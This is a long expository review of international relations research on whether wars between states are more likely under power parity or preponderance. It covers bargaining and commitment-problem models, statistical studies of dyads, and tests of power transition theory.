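A gap of 0.1 gives a 9 percent chance of war, and a gap of 0.4 gives 24 percent. The chance levels off at 25 percent once the gap reaches 0.5, but that ceiling comes from his assumption about costs. His main result, that the risk of war is lowest when power matches benefits, holds whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither is risk-seeking.

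Each school is therefore right in some circumstances. If two states hold equal shares of the prize, war is least likely when they are equally powerful, and a jump in one state's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent creates a 24 percent risk of war. If one state holds 80 percent of the prize, war is least likely when that state is much stronger. Powell thought this might explain why statistical studies of parity disagree, since few measured how benefits were divided.

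His result also weakens Blainey's claim that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength. In Powell's example, both governments know the exact odds and may still fight, because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon objected to Blainey on the different ground that two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate of the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but a weak state gains by bluffing, and a strong one may ruin its plans by revealing them. Japan, for example, could hardly have told Russia how it meant to win in 1904 without ruining its surprise attack on the Russian fleet.

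Fearon thought secrecy might also explain why small states sometimes fight wars they expect to lose. Finland fought the Soviet Union, and the Chechens fought Russia, perhaps to show that they would be hard to rule.

However, the results depend on how the states bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or fight, and the balance of power has no effect on the chance of war. In Powell's model, states can exchange offers, and any use of force starts a war. Real disputes include both kinds of behaviour, so it is hard to know which model applies to a given crisis.

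### When power is about to shift

Powell came to think that secrecy was a poor explanation for some wars, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses Britain in 1939 as an example. After German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became more certain of Hitler's aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler. If ignorance had caused the war, Britain should have become more willing to make a deal as it learned what Hitler wanted.

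Powell examined cases in which the states have no secrets from each other. They may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger, because it can't credibly promise today not to use its future power, a difficulty known as a *commitment problem*.

Here is a simplified version of his argument. Let the prize be worth 1 today and F in the future, so F measures how much the future matters compared with today. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war now and p2 of winning one later. War would cost it c, and would cost the rising state c'. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on, so fighting now is worth:

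p1(1 + F) − c

To prevent this, the rising state can give up the entire prize today, which is worth 1. But its promises about the future are limited, because later it could get (1 − p2)F − c' by fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves at most p2F + c' for the declining state, so the most the declining state can hope for from peace is:

1 + p2F + c'

If fighting now is worth more than this, no believable offer can prevent war. In the table, F is 9.

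| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | No |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 4.45 | No |

Parity has no special importance here. In the second row, the rising state overtakes its rival and nobody attacks. In the third row, the declining state attacks a rival that would have remained weaker. Organski also expected the challenger to start the war, but in this case the declining state does.

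The danger of war depends heavily on the speed of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps, it would have no reason to attack at any of them. At the first step, fighting would be worth 4.5 and peace could be worth up to 5.55. By Organski's reasoning, slowing a challenger that is already close to parity prolongs the danger, but by Powell's it should make war less likely, because the declining state loses less power each year and is easier to compensate. A sudden change, such as a new weapon or perhaps a breakthrough in AI, is more dangerous than steady growth.

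Fearon, who had made a similar argument in 1995, stressed that a declining state may fear the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He applied this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more Gulf oil would have given it a great deal of influence over American policy.

Powell also argued that weapons favouring whoever strikes first are dangerous because they create a sudden shift in power, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Either has a 70 percent chance of winning it by attacking first, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, so no division of the prize can give both states that much. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself. Europe's governments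 had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, so he thought first-strike advantages mainly made other disputes harder to settle.

The last row of the table is a rough stand-in for nuclear war. The greater damage from war makes an attack less attractive to the declining state and makes the rising state's promises more believable, since it too would give up a lot to avoid a war. This supports the deterrence theorists against Kugler's view that nuclear parity is dangerous. It doesn't fully answer him, because the states in this model choose only between peace and all-out war, so neither can gamble on a limited seizure.

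Peace can also fail when neither side is rising, because deterring an attack is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States into war or "some form of dictatorial government". Suppose two rivals spend 20 percent of their combined resources on defence every year, and a war would permanently destroy 15 percent of those resources. The winner could stop paying for defence, so if both care enough about the distant future, Powell finds that at least one of them will prefer to fight.

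### Bargaining over power itself

Under the assumptions so far, the prize has no effect on who would win a war. Powell credits R. Harrison Wagner, a political scientist who wrote about the balance of power in 1994, with the argument that these assumptions may leave out an important cause of war. A state that gives up a province may make its rival stronger, and the rival can then demand another. Pericles expressed this fear about Megara.

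Fearon found in 1996 that such concessions need not lead to war. If each piece of territory adds only a little to the rival's strength, the rival does best to keep its demands small enough that the other state prefers to give way each time. The losing state may end up with very little, but at no point would it gain by fighting. War becomes possible if one concession changes the balance of power sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass or a fortified border might. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia, whose border defences were in the territory that Hitler demanded in 1938. The size of the change required depends on which side is making the demands. In one version of the model, where war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points for war to become possible.

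States might avoid a war over a coming shift in power by negotiating about the shift itself. In the table's first row, the rising state could accept limits on its weapons that leave its rival with a 40 percent chance of winning later instead of 5 percent. Its rival would then have no reason to attack. The rising state would gain too, because a settlement that gives its rival 4.5 leaves the rising state with 5.5, and it expects only 4.5 from a war now.

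*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) showed that in a two-state model of this kind, no shift in power, however large or fast, leads to war if the states can freely trade the sources of their strength. Chadefaux noted that governments often make such deals. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over the missiles themselves in the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1987 they agreed to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

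A limit on power prevents war only if both sides expect it to last, and some of his other examples show how fragile such limits are. France pulled its troops back 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and the two countries were at war within a week. The peace settlement of 1919 barred German forces from the Rhineland, but Hitler sent them back in 1936.

Chadefaux himself noted that disarming to reassure one rival may expose a state to another, and that domestic opponents may block the deal. He added that some kinds of power are hard to trade. Economic growth makes a country's people richer as well as its army stronger, so a government can't easily give up the military benefit alone. This is a serious limitation for the cases that interested Organski, who thought challengers rose mainly through industrialisation at home.

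### When institutions lag behind armies

International institutions also give states benefits, but these institutions change slowly. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the five powers chosen in 1945, so India has no veto even though it has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) distinguishes a state's military power, which determines its chance of winning a war, from its political power, which determines what it gets in peacetime.

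In the simplest version of the model, the two sides can't negotiate. They learn what a war would cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and then decide whether to attack. Suppose a state has half the military power and a tenth of the political power. It would gain 0.4 before costs by attacking, so it attacks if the cost is below 0.4. The chance of war is therefore 40 percent, equal to the gap between its military and political power. Only the side with too little political power for its military power attacks. Powell's formula gives a lower risk for the same gap, 24 percent, because the other side can offer concessions.

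Herrera and colleagues also analyze a two-period version of their model, in which an early war may not be decisive. A partial victory in the first period gives the winner more military and political power in the second, so far-sighted governments can be more willing to fight. If the sides can negotiate over each period's benefits, war disappears from the second period but can still occur in the first, because they can't make a binding agreement about the power that an indecisive war would give the winner. Herrera and colleagues report that data on past wars are consistent with their theory.

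### What this keeps of Organski and Waltz

These models support Organski's view that power alone can't explain war. A challenger that catches up with the leader is dangerous only if it has too little of what it wants, and the leader can avoid war by making concessions. The models are even closer to Gilpin's view, as Powell acknowledged, because Gilpin thought hegemonic wars arose when a leader's privileges outlasted its strength. But they don't support a general rule that preponderance is safe. A state that suddenly becomes dominant has as much reason to demand a larger share as a challenger that catches up. Iraq and other former Soviet clients may have faced such a state after the Cold War.

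Like Waltz, the models also start from anarchy. In Fearon's model, states understand each other's motives perfectly. Even if a rising state sincerely wishes to avoid war, its rival can still be right to distrust it. Bargaining models also allow for a peace in which a very weak state gets almost nothing, which realists would see as a reason to fear strong states. The models explain how such a peace lasts without claiming that it is fair.

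### What critics say the models leave out

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that commitment problems explain why wars start but not why they stop. If a state attacks and cripples a rising rival, the attacker becomes the one gaining power, and it can't promise not to exploit its advantage. If mistrust caused the war, it should also keep the war going until one side is unable to fight. Gartzke concluded that such wars must be long, costly and rare, and that governments would usually foresee this and make a deal. This limits how many wars the theory can explain. But Organski and Gilpin wanted to explain long, costly and rare wars, and the Second World War in Europe did end with the complete defeat and occupation of Germany.

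Gartzke thought uncertainty was the more important cause, but he concluded that it also makes wars hard to predict. A government that could tell its offer would lead to war would usually offer more, so the facts that decide whether a crisis becomes a war must be hidden from the governments involved. Researchers are unlikely to know more than those governments did. In Powell's example, someone who knew the balance of power and the division of the prize exactly could say only that the chance of war was 24 percent. Such an estimate would be useful for comparing many crises, but it would not show which of them would end in war.

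The basic models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell (2006) showed how a leader's wish to stay in office can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two equally strong states divide a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a tenth of it. One state's leader has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime and an 80 percent chance after a victory, and he values the prize only if he stays in power. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 to him. Because he has only a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime, he needs at least 72 percent of the prize to accept peace. The other state expects 0.45 from war and will concede at most 55 percent. They fight, although a deal would have left both countries better off.

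Most of these models also have only two states. Balance-of-power theorists often argue that equal power is safe because a would-be conqueror would face a coalition, and Powell acknowledged that he couldn't test this with a two-state model. His argument applies to each school's claims about a pair of rivals, but not to claims about alliances.

It is also hard to test whether benefits match power, because nobody has a good measure of the benefits. Researchers can measure territory and count votes in an institution, but a government may care more about status, or about one small island, than about everything else in dispute. Powell acknowledged in 1996 that he had no way to measure what the status quo was worth to a state. Researchers who infer the mismatch from the outbreak of war would repeat the circular reasoning that was a problem for Organski's idea of satisfaction.

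## Whether equal states fight each other more often than unequal ones

Most statistical studies of war take many pairs of states, compare the two sides' strength, and count how often equal and unequal pairs fight. They don't try to measure benefits. The usual unit is the dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one calendar year, so France and Germany count as a new case for every year in which both existed.

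### What the main studies found

In one of the early tests, *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition among Contiguous Asian Dyads* (1976), the German sociologist Erich Weede studied neighbouring Asian states from 1950 to 1969. He argued that a moderate advantage would do little to prevent war, and that one side needed about ten times the other's power. His data mostly supported this, but the result was statistically significant only when he combined power with other explanations of war. The study also had few wars to compare, because it covered only two decades on one continent.

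Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss came closer to the balance-of-power view in *Power, Alliance, and the Escalation of International Conflict* (1984). They examined 256 conflicts between 1815 and 1965 and asked which escalated until both sides used force. Conflicts between two major powers escalated less often than conflicts between a major power and a minor one. But they measured strength by major-power status, so Britain and Italy count as equals in 1910.

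Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered pairs of states worldwide from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 dyad-years. Bremer measured power with CINC and tested it alongside six other conditions. War was most likely to begin between neighbours. The lack of an alliance, of advanced economies and of democracy came next in importance. The lack of an overwhelming power advantage also made war more likely, which supported Weede's claim, but it ranked fifth.

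Daniel Geller's *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* (1993) covers 456 militarised disputes within 29 pairs of long-standing rivals between 1816 and 1986. A dispute was about twice as likely to involve war when the rivals were equally powerful, or moving towards equality, as when one was clearly stronger or pulling ahead. This is probably the best early evidence for power transition theory, because every pair was able to fight and had something to fight about.

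Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested the idea of regional hierarchies on the great powers and the states of South America in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996). As in Werner and Kugler's study, they treated an unusually fast military build-up as the sign of dissatisfaction. War was most likely when two states were near parity and the challenger was arming in this way. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke returned to his other regions and found that African states fought each other less than the rest of his results led him to expect. Many African governments may have been too poor, or too busy with rebels at home, to attack a neighbour, which would mean that parity is dangerous only between states able to fight a war.

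William Moul's *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers* (2003), which covers 1816 to 1989, found that war was more likely between great powers that were roughly equal. Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) covered pairs of states of all sizes. It also found that unequal pairs were less prone to conflict, but that conflict becomes more likely as either state grows more powerful.

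Siverson and Tennefoss are the exception in this list, and one reason may be that they studied conflicts already under way. Suppose that 1,000 equal pairs get into 40 disputes, of which 8 become wars, while 1,000 unequal pairs get into 20 disputes, of which 5 become wars. The equal pairs fight more wars, but equality looks safer in a study of disputes alone, because 20 percent of the disputes between equals escalate, compared with 25 percent of the others. That could reconcile Siverson and Tennefoss with Bremer, but not with Geller, who also studied disputes, so the crude measure of strength probably matters as well.

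The table gives the main results. Its last row comes from the online textbook chapter that found support for each school in the same data.

| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weede | Neighbouring Asian states, 1950–69 | War less likely at ten to one, but only significant alongside other factors |
| Siverson and Tennefoss | 256 conflicts, 1815–1965 | Conflicts between major powers escalated less often |
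| Bremer | About 200,000 dyad-years, 1816–1965 | Lack of overwhelming preponderance ranked fifth among the conditions for war |
| Geller | 456 disputes between 29 pairs of rivals, 1816–1986 | War about twice as likely at or near parity |
| Lemke and Werner | Great powers and South America | War most likely with parity and a military build-up |
| Moul | Great powers, 1816–1989 | War more likely at rough parity |
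| Hegre | Pairs of states of all sizes | Unequal pairs fight less, but added power raises the risk |
| *The Balance of Power and War* | Directed pairs of states, 1816–2014 | A tenfold advantage raises a state's odds of starting a confrontation by 21 percent |

### How small the difference is

The 21 percent in the last row applies to a very small probability. Take two neighbours that are not major powers, have capitals 500 kilometres apart and have gone 20 years without a confrontation. With the coefficients in *The Balance of Power and War*, the chance that a particular one of them starts a confrontation in the next year is about 0.45 percent if they are equally strong, and about 0.55 percent if that state is ten times as strong as its neighbour.

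Geography makes far more difference. In the same model, being neighbours multiplies the odds of a confrontation by about 23, and the presence of a major power multiplies them by about 3. If the two equal states were 8,000 kilometres apart instead, the yearly chance of a confrontation would fall from 0.45 percent to about 0.01 percent.

Wars are rarer than confrontations. In Bremer's data, a war began in fewer than one in every 2,000 dyad-years. If parity doubled a pair's annual risk of war from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,500, the chance of at least one war over fifty years would rise from about 1.7 percent to 3.3 percent. That difference might matter a great deal to a government with one dangerous neighbour, but it would be a poor basis for predicting that two particular states will fight.

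A power ratio also doesn't measure what either state wants. Norway and Denmark are close to equal, and so were Iran and Iraq in 1980, but only Iran and Iraq had a serious quarrel. Organski never claimed that two contented states would fight because they were equal. If he was right, a study that mixes contented pairs with hostile ones will tend to understate the danger of parity. A state with 80 percent of its rival's power may have spent decades catching up or falling behind, and the ratio doesn't show which. Power transition theorists worry only about states that are catching up. The studies by Geller and by Lemke and Werner come closest to testing the theory because they measure shifts in power or signs of dissatisfaction.

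### Which states are able to fight

Bolivia and Nepal have never fought each other because neither could get an army to the other, whatever their relative power. Most pairs of states are like this, and they can distort a comparison between equal and unequal pairs in either direction. If many of them happen to be equal, parity will look peaceful. The United States, by contrast, can reach most countries and is much stronger than almost all of them, so its wars against small states make inequality look dangerous.

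Researchers usually deal with this by controlling for distance, or by keeping only pairs that are neighbours or include a major power. Hegre thought most studies still failed to allow properly for size. He borrowed the "gravity model" economists use to predict trade, in which two countries interact more if they are large and less if they are far apart. Large countries have more means to fight and more interests to fight over. He argued that size and distance together were more strongly linked to conflict than any other factor found in studies of pairs.

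This changes what follows from the finding on preponderance. Here is a simplified version of his argument with invented numbers. Let L be the power of the larger state and S the power of the smaller one, and suppose that:

odds of conflict = k × L^0.5 × S^0.5 × (S/L)^0.2

The first two powers show that stronger states fight more, and the last term shows that unequal pairs fight less. The constant k covers distance and everything else. Collecting the exponents gives:

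odds of conflict = k × L^0.3 × S^0.7

If two pairs of states have the same L × S, the more unequal pair has lower odds of conflict, as power transition theorists would expect. But if the larger state in a pair doubles its power, the odds of conflict rise by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23 percent. The pair is now more unequal, but the added power matters more than the added inequality. If the smaller state doubles its power, the odds rise by about 62 percent.

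Hegre found this general pattern in his data, in which a unilateral increase in one country's power raised the risk of conflict. On these results, a country that arms until nobody can match it should expect more conflict with any given country, even if unequal pairs are more peaceful than equal ones. This gives some support to realists, who have always said that other states should worry about a powerful country's growth.

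How equal two states are also depends on where they fight. The economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out in the 1960s that an army loses strength as it moves away from home, which he called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose state A has 100 units of power and state B has 50, their territories are 6,000 kilometres apart, and each army loses a tenth of its remaining strength for every 1,000 kilometres it travels. At B's border, A can use 100 × 0.9^6, or about 53 units, so the two are almost equal. At A's border, B can use only about 27, so A is nearly four times as strong.

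In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a much stronger country by most measures. The islands are about 500 kilometres from Argentina and more than 12,000 from Britain, which had only a small garrison there. A study that compares total national strength would count this as a weak state attacking a strong one, though Argentina had by far the stronger force on the islands the day it landed. Distance reduced Britain's advantage, but Britain was still strong enough to send a fleet and retake the islands.

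*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that researchers have generally overlooked this gradient and so misjudge relative power. Lemke's local hierarchies are an exception because they allow for distance and terrain, although he had to guess how much strength an army loses on bad roads or in mountains. The study also reports that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to lead to disputes.

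### Whether parity and conflict have the same cause

Even among states that can reach each other, equality may not cause them to fight. The political scientist Douglas Gibler argued in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) that parity between neighbours reflects how and when the two states developed. Neighbours that became states at about the same time, in similar terrain and with similar populations, often began with similar power and were also likely to have unsettled borders. Bolivia and Paraguay are a plausible example. Both emerged from the Spanish empire in the early nineteenth century, comparably weak and with a vague boundary through the Chaco.

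A made-up example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours have unsettled borders and a 10 percent chance of war, whatever their relative power. Another 100 have settled borders and a 2 percent chance. If 80 of the first group are equal in power but only 20 of the second are, the expected numbers of wars are:

equal pairs: 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.4

unequal pairs: 20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.02 = 3.6

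There are 100 pairs of each kind, so equal pairs seem more than twice as dangerous even though power has no effect. Geller found a difference of about this size among rivals.

Gibler reported that the link between parity and conflict largely disappeared once he controlled for the conditions in which states had entered the international system. This is a serious challenge to studies that compare different pairs of states, but less of one to Organski, who was interested in what happens when one state's power changes. If Bolivia and Paraguay had been equal since their founding a century earlier, their parity in 1930 did not result from a shift in power, whereas Germany did catch up with Britain within a few decades. Comparing the same pair before and after such a shift would remove much of the problem Gibler identified, because the pair's origins stay the same.

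Controlling for a state's early development will also hide part of the effect of its strength if that development makes it strong and its strength then deters attack. Gibler's argument is most convincing for young states with disputed borders, where the dispute is an obvious alternative explanation, and less convincing for old states, whose relative power has changed many times since they were founded.

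### Whether the power ratio measures power

Both schools care about power because it affects who would win a war. Researchers usually represent this with the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores. If the scores are 0.15 and 0.05, the first state's ratio is 0.75. This means it has 75 percent of the pair's combined measured capabilities, which is not the same as a 75 percent chance of winning.

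Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested whether the ratio could predict the outcomes of militarised disputes and found it barely better than random guessing. They built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same underlying data, and it improved on guessing by roughly ten times as much as the ratio did. That may still leave many outcomes unexplained, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the ratio than for the DOE score.

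The method takes the separate items that CINC averages and uses past disputes to estimate how much each one matters. Machine learning lets the weight of one item depend on the others, so a large population might count for more in a country that also spends heavily on its army. According to the notes to Kenkel and Carroll's replication data, they first filled gaps in the records with several plausible sets of estimates. They then trained different models on the completed data and combined the models' predictions to score each pair of states, including pairs that had never had a dispute.

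Next they put the new score into 18 earlier studies that had controlled for power, and it usually improved those studies' fit to the data. It also usually improved their predictions for cases held back from the analysis, which is the more important test because a flexible model can fit old data well by matching random variation in it.

Strength may still matter in war even though the capability ratio predicts outcomes poorly, because governments choose which disputes to enter. A weak state that challenges a stronger one may know something that researchers can't see, such as that the stronger state is busy elsewhere or cares little about the issue. Weak states with no such advantage stay out, so their expected defeats never enter the data. DOE scores have the same limitation, since the models were trained on disputes that happened and then applied to pairs of states that avoided them.

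The common measures of power are strongly correlated, but this is little help for the studies in the table, which are about parity, because two measures can both rank China above Laos and still differ on which pairs are equal. If the ratio misclassifies many equal pairs at random, the true effect of parity is probably larger than the studies' estimates. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the true effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

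### Tests of whether benefits match power

The choice of measure did change one result, for Powell's claim that war is least likely when each side's benefits match its power. William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang tested this claim in *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008) by examining the balance of power and the division of benefits together, whereas most earlier studies had looked at power alone. They did not consistently find the greatest danger where Powell would expect it.

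Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores in place of the capability ratio and found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. Powell's argument implies this result, because the gap between power and benefits is widest in that case. Preponderance can therefore be either the most dangerous or the safest distribution of power, depending on which state has it.

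Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty of measuring benefits by studying only one, as *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* (2017) does with disputed land. It finds that when the weaker of two states holds territory that both claim, an increase in the stronger state's power makes conflict more likely to begin. Guyana, for example, governs the Essequibo region, which makes up about two-thirds of the country and is claimed by its much stronger neighbour Venezuela. This evidence suggests that more Venezuelan power would make conflict between the two more likely, whereas on the simplest version of the preponderance argument it should make conflict less likely.

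Territory is a good test because everyone can see who holds it. But most pairs of states have no territorial dispute, and a challenger to the international order may care more about trade rules, alliances or status. The result therefore supports Powell's theory where it is easiest to apply. It doesn't show that the same thing happened between Britain and Germany, whose quarrel was only partly about territory.

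Some newer work drops the assumption that power has the same effect in every pair of states. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) presents a statistical model that sorts pairs into hidden groups, each with its own pattern of behaviour, and uses militarised disputes as an example. This could suit the debate well, because if extra power calms a state that already has what it wants and emboldens one that does not, the average effect may be near zero even though power matters in both cases. But a computer can always find groups in data, so researchers still have to show that the groups correspond to a real difference, such as an unsettled border.

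### What the evidence on pairs supports

Unequal states probably fight each other somewhat less often than equal ones. Studies of different samples have repeatedly found this, and the main contrary study used a crude measure of strength. But the effect is small compared with that of geography, and Gibler may be right that much of it comes from the way neighbouring states were formed. Powell's argument has been tested less, but those tests give a better reason to expect the effect of power to vary from one pair of states to another.

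The evidence that unequal states fight less often is strongest when one side has roughly a ten-to-one advantage, the threshold that Weede proposed and that Bremer also found to matter. Great powers seldom have such an advantage over each other. By Lind's figures, the leading state's economy has usually been at most about six times the size of another great power's. The finding therefore helps explain why small countries rarely fight much larger ones, but it is of little use for judging whether a leader and a rising rival will fight.

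## Whether great-power war follows when one power overtakes another

The studies of pairs mostly do not test Organski's own claim, which was about a handful of very strong states. In *The War Ledger*, he and Kugler checked whether wars among those states had followed one state overtaking another.

### The War Ledger test

Organski and Kugler compared the strongest states in pairs over periods of about twenty years, because they thought a shift in power needed roughly that long to build up before a war. They measured power by gross national product. Each observation is one pair in one period. Kugler and Organski reprinted the results in their 1989 review:

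| Balance between the two states | Observations | With war |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars came with an overtaking, but five other overtakings were peaceful. On this evidence, an overtaking may be necessary for a major war, but it isn't enough to cause one.

With only 20 observations, chance could produce some of this pattern. Suppose the five wars had fallen at random. The chance that all of them would miss the four cases of preponderance is:

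(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16) ≈ 0.28

The chance that all of them would land in the ten cases of overtaking is:

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) × (6/16) ≈ 0.016

The table is therefore fairly good evidence that overtaking is dangerous, but almost none that preponderance is safe. A quarter of the observations included a war. If preponderance carried that same risk, four peaceful cases would not be surprising, and it would take eleven to bring the chance of finding no war below 5 percent. The middle row also weakens any argument for preponderance based on the table, because parity without overtaking was just as peaceful.

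Both calculations assume five separate wars. The archive record of the data, Organski and Kugler's *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (1986), lists only four: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. So at least one war must fill more than one entry, presumably because several pairs fought in it. Dropping one duplicate leaves four wars in 19 observations. The chance that all four would be among the nine remaining overtakings is about 3 percent, and the chance that none would be among the preponderance cases is 35 percent. If the five entries came from only three wars, those figures would be about 7 and 45 percent, and the link between overtaking and war would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

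The choice of wars also affects the results. Organski and Kugler looked for wars in which great powers made an all-out effort and could lose territory or population. Their data begin in 1870, so they exclude the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria, which lasted only seven weeks but settled who would lead Germany. In *Escalation to world war*, Houweling and Siccama (1992) used the 1866 war to argue that a war doesn't have to be large to transform the international order.

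### Why the challengers attacked late and lost

Organski first expected challengers to attack while they were still weaker than the leading power, but in the wars studied in *The War Ledger*, they fought after overtaking it. German output, for example, passed British output a few years before 1914.

This result was awkward for power transition theorists. One of the three balance-of-power claims that Organski and Kugler had set out was that the stronger side is the likely aggressor. If challengers attack once they are ahead, balance-of-power theorists were right about that, even if they were wrong about parity. Power transition theorists also had to explain why a state that was overtaking its rival peacefully would risk a war. DiCicco and Levy saw signs of degeneration in how the research programme dealt with the timing of these wars and who starts them.

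The political scientist William Thompson repeated the test in 1983 over a much longer period, using naval power instead of output. His results suggested the opposite, that challengers fought before they had caught up. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they rely on different measures of power. In 1914, one of the theory's most important cases, Germany had a larger economy than Britain but a smaller fleet, so the war began after Germany had overtaken Britain in output but while it still trailed in naval power. Using the theory to predict when wars begin therefore requires deciding which measure counts.

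The challengers also lost both world wars, which is strange if they were ahead. Organski and Kugler explained that the leader had stronger allies. Suppose the challenger has 105 units of power and its allies have 30, while the leader has 100 and its allies have 120. The challenger has overtaken the leader, but its side enters the war with 135 units against 220.

That explains why the challengers lost, but it makes their attacks harder to understand, since a government that could add up the strength of each side would not have started a war. One answer is that the challengers expected some of the leader's friends to stay out. Lebow and the classicist Daniel Tompkins, writing in the Washington Monthly, note that in 1914 leaders in Vienna and Berlin thought Russia would stay out, or that France would if Russia fought, and never considered that the United States might join. This is closer to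 Blainey's account of war, in which governments misjudge their strength, than to Organski's.

### Later tests

Organski and Kugler had chosen their periods with the wars in mind, which could favour their theory. Houweling and Siccama avoided this by dividing the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly twenty years, regardless of when wars occurred. They also included every pair of major powers instead of only the strongest few. They counted a pair as unequal if the two states' capability shares differed by 20 percent or more. In the test, first published in 1988, they found that overtakings were linked to war among major powers generally. This supports the theory more broadly than *The War Ledger* did, but it also suggests that leadership of the whole system matters less than Organski thought.

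Woosang Kim accounted for allies by adding to each rival's power a share of other states' power, based on how closely their alliances matched the rival's own. In his 1989 and 1991 studies of the period since 1816, equality between the two sides, allies included, predicted great-power war better than equality between the two rivals alone. *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim 1992) applied the same idea to the period from 1648 to 1815. States could catch up by finding allies even before industrialisation, when Organski had thought his theory could not apply.

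Kim built an index of power for the period from army size, population and sea power. He then estimated how the chance of war changed as the weaker side rose from 15 percent of the stronger side's power to equality. In his illustrative calculation, the chance rose by 34 percentage points, from about 62 to 96 percent. The increase is more informative than the two levels because he set the other variables in his model to zero.

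He acknowledged that the cases were not independent. Ten of the pairs come from the years 1800 to 1815, and most of those were involved in the same wars, so he treated his significance tests as a rough guide. His list of great powers also leaves out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire, partly because he had no naval figures for them. This is a large gap, because Austria and Prussia fought each other repeatedly in the eighteenth century.

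Kim's results directly challenge balance-of-power theory, which recommends alliances that make the weaker side as strong as its rival. But governments often look for allies because they expect a war. In that case, the expectation of war could have produced the equality between the two sides.

In 1992 Kim and the political scientist James Morrow asked when a war would start during a shift in power. In their model, the rising state weighs fighting now against waiting until it is stronger, while the declining state weighs it against facing worse odds later. Whether war comes depends on how their attitudes to those risks differ. The moment when the two draw level has no special importance. A rise that both sides can foresee should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether it ends at 70, 100 or 130 percent of the rival's strength. Kim and Morrow also doubted that grievances build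 up until they cause a huge war, because a leading state that saw this coming would grant demands along the way. They concluded that war is more likely when both sides expect to suffer little from it.

Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park revisited the original test in 1997 using two measures of power, GDP and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), and found that support for the theory depended partly on which they used. The choice of measure can shift the date of an overtaking by decades. The United States passed Britain in the 1870s by GDP, but only in the 1890s by CINC.

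Most of these tests have similar results, even though they use different periods, lists of states and measures. But any study that covers 1816 to 1975 relies heavily on the two world wars, so four such studies are not four independent confirmations. Kim's study of 1648 to 1815 is more valuable because it draws on earlier wars, although some states are missing from it.

### Whether wars cause overtakings

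In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) argued that power transition theory reverses cause and effect. They found that overtakings are very rare, have mostly been peaceful, and result from wars more often than they cause them. Germany's economy, for instance, was larger than Britain's in 1938 but much smaller in 1946, after Germany's defeat. Lebow and Valentino also denied that any state had ever arranged the international system to suit itself for long at the expense of the other major powers, which would mean that a challenger has no such order to overthrow.

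Their finding that overtakings are rare depends on an unusual measure of power. As Lebow explains in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), they multiplied each country's GDP by its population. GDP is already population times output per head, so this counts population twice. A country with four times as many people as its rival needs only a sixteenth of the rival's output per head to rank as its equal. On this measure, Russia was the leading power from the early eighteenth century until the United States passed it in 1895, and China passed the United States in the 1980s. Germany never ranked first, so on this measure the First World War could not have been a war of overtaking.

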